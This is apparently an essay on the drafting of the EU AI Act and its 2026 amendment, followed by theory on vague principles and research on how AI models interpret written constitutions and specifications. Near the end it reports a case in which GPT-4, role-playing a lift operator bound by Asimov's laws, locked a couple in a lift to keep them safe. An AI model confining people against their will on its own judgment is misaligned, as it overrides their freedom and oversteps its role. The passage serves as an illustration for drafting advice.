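The Commission's guidelines can settle the meaning of a term faster than a standard can. In February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, the Commission published guidelines on them, including the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education. Article 5 doesn't say which data a system must use to fall under this ban, but Article 3 defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that relies on biometric data. The Commission read the two together and concluded that the ban covers inferences from faces, voices or typing rhythm, but not from the content of a text. On that reading, the ban prevents an employer from using a webcam to detect anger among its staff, but not from using software that looks for anger in their emails.

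The Commission also read "workplace" broadly enough to include recruitment, so an employer may not use applicants' faces in a video interview to score their enthusiasm. The guidelines therefore narrowed one term of the ban and widened another. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but few companies will want to challenge a reading that the authorities share.

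In November 2025 the Commission was preparing twelve more sets of guidance, on subjects from the rights assessment to "substantial modification". The 2026 amendment increased the reliance on guidance. The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale, but the Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

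### An amendment in under eight months

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly citing delays in standards and in the appointment of national authorities. The proposal had no impact assessment because the Commission considered the changes "technical in nature". That description fits the corrections to procedures better than the plans to free companies from the duty to ensure AI literacy and to stop requiring registration of listed systems that providers had declared not to be high-risk.

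| | AI Act | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Impact assessment | Five options compared | None |
| Council mandate | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament's vote and first trilogue | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023, fifth trilogue | 6 May 2026, third trilogue |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 |
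| Proposal to signature | Almost 38 months | Under 8 months |

The amendment passed quickly mainly because of a deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so legislators separated the AI amendments from a larger digital package and fast-tracked them. The regulation took effect six days before that date. The negotiators also had an existing law to work from and far fewer open questions than in 2023.

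The institutions took somewhat different sides than before. The Council's mandate put "the brakes on" the Commission's plans, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*. Parliament worked through the same two committees as in 2023, now with the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara as rapporteurs. It rejected the Commission's plans on literacy and registration, and the regulation keeps a simpler form of registration. However, Parliament wanted to loosen the Act more than the governments did for AI in products.

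### The failed trilogue of 28 April

The dispute was about Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws in two sections. A high-risk AI component in a lift or medical device falls under Section A and must meet Articles 8 to 15 directly. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, where most of the Act doesn't apply and its requirements reach products only through the sector's own rules. In March, the European Parliament voted in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) to move all of Section A into Section B. Members argued that overlapping rules raised costs without improving safety.

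Almost all the governments opposed the move, according to a note of 30 April from the Council of the EU. The Presidency, then held by Cyprus, had offered Parliament six concessions, including a power for the Commission to switch off requirements that a product law already covers. It reported that Parliament had seemed "on the verge of accepting" before it refused. (This is the Presidency's account, in a note that also calls its own offer "very generous".)

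The Presidency then asked the ambassadors which of four options they could support. Option A was the existing offer. Option B gave the Commission a deadline and added quality management to the duties it could limit. Option C extended that power to the other duties of providers and the supply chain. Option D moved only machinery to Section B.

The final regulation includes the substance of both options C and D. The Commission must also use delegated acts, which Parliament can veto, instead of the implementing acts the Presidency had offered, which member states supervise. Parliament lost on the other product laws but got more than any single option on the list. Ambassadors confirmed the deal a week later (Council of the European Union, *Letter sent to the European Parliament*, 2026). On 16 June Parliament adopted the agreed text as a single compromise amendment, as it had in 2024. None of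 the fourteen amendments from groups on the right passed.

The 2026 amendment dropped an exception that would have excused providers from identifying risks that a system's intended purpose "manifestly" does not pose. The Presidency's example was machinery, which seldom affects most fundamental rights. Moving machinery to Section B removed much of the need for the exception, which may be why the amendment leaves Article 9 unchanged.

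### Machinery and safety components

The Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, and ensure a level of protection "consistent" with the Act. The technical requirements for a factory robot's manufacturer may therefore change little. But the provisions they must reflect do not include Article 26, which covers deployers. An employer that installs a robot with a high-risk safety component no longer seems to have a duty under the Act to inform its workers first, unless the system also has a listed use.

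The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, as set by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. In a lift, software that checks whether the doors are clear still qualifies, but software that only shortens waiting times no longer does.

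*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* limits how providers can use this definition. Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. Parliament's version would have covered only components that a product needs to comply with safety law, which would have been easier on manufacturers.

### Later dates and older systems

The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for products, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed starting them six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with those two dates as the latest possible. The regulation instead fixes the dates, as Parliament preferred. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. If the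 logging standard appears on schedule, providers will have about six months to adapt to it.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly. The recitals apply this to the type and model, so if one unit is sold before the rules start, identical units sold later are exempt too. A vendor could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged to private employers for years without meeting Articles 9, 10 or 14. But systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

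### Sensitive data against bias

The permission to process sensitive data to find and correct bias has moved from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Parliament had used that number in 2023 for its article of general principles. The permission now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of any other AI system or model. An employer can therefore test whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority among its own applicants, who may differ from those the vendor tested.

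The Commission had also wanted to lower the threshold from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". According to Mondaq's chronology, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in January 2026 but asked for stronger safeguards. Parliament restored "strictly" for providers of high-risk systems and left it out for everyone else. The final text includes it for both groups. The word determines how hard an organisation must look for alternatives before it collects data on people's health or religion.

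The six conditions have not changed, so an employer seems unable to share the data with the vendor, who may be the only one who can fix the model. Paragraph 2 also expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

### The new bans

The Commission proposed no new bans in November 2025. In March, Parliament added one on "nudifier" tools, which make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Parliament's text did not mention child sexual abuse material. The ban on such material probably came from the Council's side, because the note of 30 April presents both bans together as a revision of a text that the ambassadors had approved on 22 April.

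The Act now bans selling such a system if its purpose is to produce this material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A general image generator with working safeguards is therefore legal, even if someone occasionally gets around them. Deployers break the law only if they use a system in order to make the material.

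In the 22 April text, the article on the nudifier ban covered altering an existing image only if the change increased nudity. By 30 April this limit was only in a recital, because Parliament argued that the recital was enough. The final regulation has it in an article again (Article 5(1b)), probably for certainty, since a recital cannot take anything out of a ban. The April draft of the recital on which body parts count included parts visible through wet or transparent clothing, but the final recital does not mention them.

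Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before August had until the same day to mark their output as artificial. The Commission had proposed giving them six months and Parliament three, and they settled on four.

### AI literacy, from a level to an effort

AI literacy is the only general duty from Parliament's 2023 mandate that was included in the Act's articles and applied to every AI system, from spam filters to triage software. It derives from the guidelines' idea that people should be able to make informed decisions about AI.

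| Text | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament mandate, 2023 (draft Article 4b) | Providers and deployers; the EU and member states promote literacy | Ensure a "sufficient level" among staff, enough to help the company comply with the Act |
| Article 4, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Ensure a sufficient level "to their best extent" |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage companies to ensure a sufficient level |
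| Parliament, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Support the "improvement" of literacy, without guaranteeing a specific level |
| Article 4, 2026 | Providers and deployers | Support the "development" of literacy, without guaranteeing any individual's level |

Under the 2024 text, a company that gave its staff a chatbot had to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy among them, although nobody had specified what level was sufficient. Now it only has to take measures to support their AI literacy. A one-hour course would probably be enough, regardless of what the staff learn from it. The separate rule that people overseeing high-risk systems must be competent and trained has not changed.

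AI literacy was one of the main disputes in Parliament's committees, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). The Commission argued that imposing the same duty on all companies was ineffective and burdened small firms. Parliament accepted that the duty was too strict but kept it on companies. The first sentence of Article 4 in the final text differs from Parliament's version by one word, with "development" in place of "improvement". Parliament very probably saved the duty, though in a weaker form than it had proposed in 2023.

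The final recital keeps the Commission's reasoning. Parliament had deleted the sentence about the burden on small firms, which also calls literacy a priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", but the final text includes it. The article that the recital introduces still imposes an obligation, though a company accused of doing too little could cite that sentence.

Unlike the final version, the Commission's would have released every company from the duty. Counting changed words would miss this main difference, because both versions keep most of the 2024 sentence and only the Commission's keeps the phrase "a sufficient level".

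The 2026 amendment strengthened enforcement against some companies. The 2024 Act's list of provisions with EU-wide fines omits both the right to an explanation and the literacy duty. The amendment makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in very large platforms and search engines. Under Article 75c, the AI Office can fine these providers for breaking any applicable provision, even one not on the list. It can also fine a deployer that is the provider itself or belongs to the same group. The AI Office could therefore fine a model developer that used its own hiring tool and refused to explain a rejection. National law would still govern any penalty for a supermarket that did the same with a tool it had bought.

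## Why agreement on a principle weakens when it is made precise

No member of the expert group refused to sign the 2019 guidelines, but the legislators who turned them into articles argued over single adjectives. Lobbying explains part of this difference, but industry lobbyists sat in the expert group too. Theories from law and philosophy suggest that a principle would lose support as it became law even if nobody lobbied.

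### Agreement without a shared meaning

People can agree on something without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, calls such agreements "incompletely theorised". Some are agreements on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, and let divided societies adopt constitutions. Others are about particular practices, which people accept for different reasons.

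The guidelines' fairness requirement is an agreement on an abstract phrase. A trade union and a bank can both sign up to fair AI, even if the union is thinking about who gets hired and the bank is thinking about treating equal credit risks equally. They discover the disagreement when someone has to write down which biases a provider must correct. On this account, the dispute existed before the precise drafting, because the original agreement covered less than it seemed to.

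Precision can also help people to agree. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how judges who disagree on an abstraction settle the case on narrower, more specific grounds. The negotiators of the AI Act did much the same when they accepted two existing accessibility directives, which didn't require them to agree on a theory of equality, but not an article promising "equal access". Agreement may therefore be hardest at the middle stage, where a text is specific enough to show who will bear the burden but doesn't yet refer to anything both sides already accept.

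Better definitions cannot settle every disagreement. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, produce endless disputes that are still "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". Such a concept names a valued achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently. New circumstances can also change what counts as achieving it. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

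Gallie's example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction or spin, and each team's supporters call their team the champions because they think it plays the game best. Measuring the speed of every ball would not settle the argument, because the supporters disagree about how much speed matters.

Gallie argues that people who disagree about a concept are still disputing the same concept if their versions all developed from an example they all accept as correct. Otherwise, they may simply be using one word for different concepts. Of the seven requirements, fairness probably passes this test, since all sides appeal to the same tradition of equal treatment and weigh its parts differently. Transparency probably doesn't, because it covers both an explanation for a rejected applicant and a manual for the employer.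 A legislator can require both without settling any philosophical dispute, so disagreement about the concept is a poor reason for leaving the applicant out of Article 13.

Negotiators can also use vague words on purpose. In its summary of American legal practice, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that each drafter can read a preferred meaning into an ambiguous text and so becomes more willing to vote for it. A government that wants strict human oversight and one that wants very little can both accept "appropriate" oversight. But drafters may also choose broad words because they can't foresee how a technology will develop. If they disagreed, the dispute should start again when somebody tries to define the word, whereas if they lacked information, a definition should follow without much argument once they have it.

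### Principles without a profession

At least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI by 2019. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found that such documents were converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

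Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why this consensus was worth less than it seemed. The principles resemble those of medical ethics, but medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

- a common aim, the patient's health, with a duty to put the patient's interests first;
- a long professional history that has produced norms of good conduct;
- tested methods for turning principles into practice;
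- legal and professional accountability, including the loss of a licence.

Without specific requirements, developers decide for themselves what "fair" means. Mittelstadt argues that even if everyone accepts a principle, this does not justify the specific requirements that somebody derives from it, so each added detail needs its own reasons. A bank can agree that credit scoring should be fair without agreeing to any particular test of fairness.

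The AI Act supplies some of what was missing. It has fines, and technical standards are supposed to provide the methods. But it doesn't require providers to put the people affected first. The maker of a hiring tool still works for the employer who buys it. Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach could count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with such duties, and by that test the Act is at best a partial success.

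### The cost of a rule and the cost of a standard

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats precision as a question of cost and timing. A rule gets its content before people act, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A standard gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether someone drove at a reasonable speed. (The harmonised standards under the AI Act are closer to Kaplow's rules, because they give the detail in advance. The Act's own words "appropriate" and "acceptable" are standards in Kaplow's sense.)

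A rule usually costs more to write than a standard, but a standard costs more each time somebody has to work out what it requires. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, and a standard costs 20 to write and 5 per use. After n uses, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 20 + 5n. These are equal at n = 20, so the rule is cheaper if it is used more than 20 times.

| Uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
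|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 45 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 520 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5,020 |

By this calculation, a law that thousands of companies must apply should contain few standards. One reply is that rules on new technology go out of date. If legislators have to rewrite a rule twice, writing it costs 300 in total, and it must be used 70 times rather than 20 to break even.

The totals also combine costs that fall on different people. At 100 uses, choosing the standard saves the legislators 80 but adds 400 to the costs of those who apply the law. Legislators who are short of time may therefore prefer a standard even when its total cost is much higher. The model also assumes that legislators can always write a rule at a fixed cost, but they can't adopt one if Parliament and the Council don't agree on a figure for acceptable risk.

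Above all, the calculation leaves out who decides. It compares the cost of two ways of reaching the same requirement, but different people rarely reach the same one. A provider that judges which risks are acceptable will probably draw the line in a different place than an elected parliament, a court, or the people who bear the risk. The provider also knows its own costs better than any inspector, so it can present a cheap precaution as the only feasible one.

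### Three readings of a narrower text

When a binding article covers less than the principle behind it, critics tend to see a loss, while drafters tend to see a gain in enforceable content. Legislators may also have left the decision to someone else. Each of these readings can be checked against the drafts.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the value | Specific, enforceable clauses disappear, nothing equivalent appears in another article, and an identifiable party is relieved of a burden | The deleted text was too vague to enforce, or its content turns up elsewhere |
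| Gain in enforceable content | General words give way to a named person, a task and a penalty, and specific clauses outlast vague ones | Testable duties disappear while vague ones stay |
| Transfer of the decision | Words like "appropriate" and "where applicable" multiply, clauses delegate tasks to companies or other bodies, and old disputes return in later texts | The legislators set limits that leave the later body little to decide |

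More than one reading of the same article can be right, and a program would find the evidence for some readings more easily than for others. A loss usually appears as a deletion and a gain as an insertion, but a transfer may involve only a single adjective, which barely changes the word count.

Gallie's argument makes it harder to show that a principle lost content on its way into the Act. If people can reasonably disagree about what fairness includes, an article may omit part of it on one understanding and cover it fully on another. A critic has a stronger case when an earlier draft contained a specific protection that the law lacks.

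### Written principles for AI models

Developers of AI models have a similar drafting problem. They write principles in documents called constitutions or model specifications, and train their models to follow them. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises draft answers against a principle picked at random, and developers then train a model on the revised answers. A model therefore interprets the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that telling a model to be "just" leaves the model to determine what justice requires, and suggests combining principles with examples.

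He and colleagues measured how much room for interpretation such principles leave. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude and had five other models judge whether chatbot answers in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of them. If an answer is about a spreadsheet formula, for example, one judge may treat its silence about humanity as compliance and another as a breach.

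They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. A split of four to one gives 0.72. For the five most disputed rules, they then told all the judges to use the same method of interpretation, trying each of twelve methods from American legal practice in turn. One was to read the words narrowly, and another was to read them broadly in light of their purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no instructions on how to read the rule. But while many of the methods reduced disagreement on some rules, only a few reduced it on the rule about humanity's benefit.

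In a second experiment, He and colleagues kept the judge the same and changed the wording of the rule. A single model judged each answer twelve times, once with each reading method, while a smaller model proposed new wordings. The researchers looked for versions that reduced disagreement, and in one variant they penalised large edit distances from the original. Seven people checked the results, and the published versions are those that most of them thought kept the meaning.

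| Original rule: an answer must | Revised rule: an answer must | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
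| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce" risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the new versions require less. In the first three rows, a duty to do something becomes a duty to avoid something. An answer that never mentions torture may break the old rule but complies with the new one. He and colleagues comment on this change, though one passage in their paper swaps the two versions. No lobby took part in this experiment. The search rewarded agreement among readers, and the wording that achieved it was narrower.

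The result has limits as a model of lawmaking. One language model made all the judgements, and the conversations were ordinary chats, nearly all of which would comply with a ban on promoting torture. Some of the new agreement may have arisen only because the rule no longer applied to many of them. He and colleagues also caution that consistent readings need not match what the rule's author intended.

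In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for places where principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. For more than 70,000 requests, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

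Zhang and colleagues then compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification for them. All five answers were in breach or doubtful in 1.1 percent of randomly chosen cases, and in 5.1 percent of cases where the models disagreed strongly with one another. If five different answers all fail, the specification may contain requirements that no answer can meet, and the researchers found such contradictions when they read the cases. The three models that judged compliance agreed with one another only about 70 percent of the time, often because they interpreted the same principle differently.

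Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a wider case for borrowing from law in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They propose that AI systems follow legal rules and that developers adapt legal methods of interpretation for cases the rules don't cover. They present legal compliance as a minimum, not a full solution. Their main reason is legitimacy, since laws ideally come from public and accountable processes, whereas companies write most AI specifications themselves. The AI Act fell far short of this ideal, since negotiators settled much of it in closed meetings.

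### Advice for people who write values down

Drafters should state a rule's purpose next to it, to guide readers in unforeseen cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly favours keeping the ordinary legal text alongside law written as computer code, for provisions that need judgement. It reports the view that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code. Drafters also need to specify the purpose's legal force, since a recital cannot add a duty.

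Drafters should state exceptions explicitly. He et al. describe a conversation in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played a lift operator bound by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. Told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, it locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. The laws have no exception for people's freedom to leave, so the model weighed safety against freedom on its own. Explicit exceptions can be too wide, as the Act's exceptions for the police arguably are, but people can see them and object before they take effect.

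The text should also name who decides what it leaves open. Adding a subject to Article 9's "is judged to be acceptable" would show who makes that decision, and a second clause could state who may overrule them. If an AI model interprets or drafts the rules, the choice of model also matters. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), models from six families drafted constitutions for AI agents. Each family produced a different mix of clauses, and most barely considered humans.

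Finally, they should keep a record of what they dropped. He et al. note that Constitutional AI has no equivalent of legislative history, the documents that courts consult to learn what lawmakers meant. Without such a record, nobody can tell later whether an omission was deliberate. A useful record would give the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. The EU's four-column document leaves out the reason.
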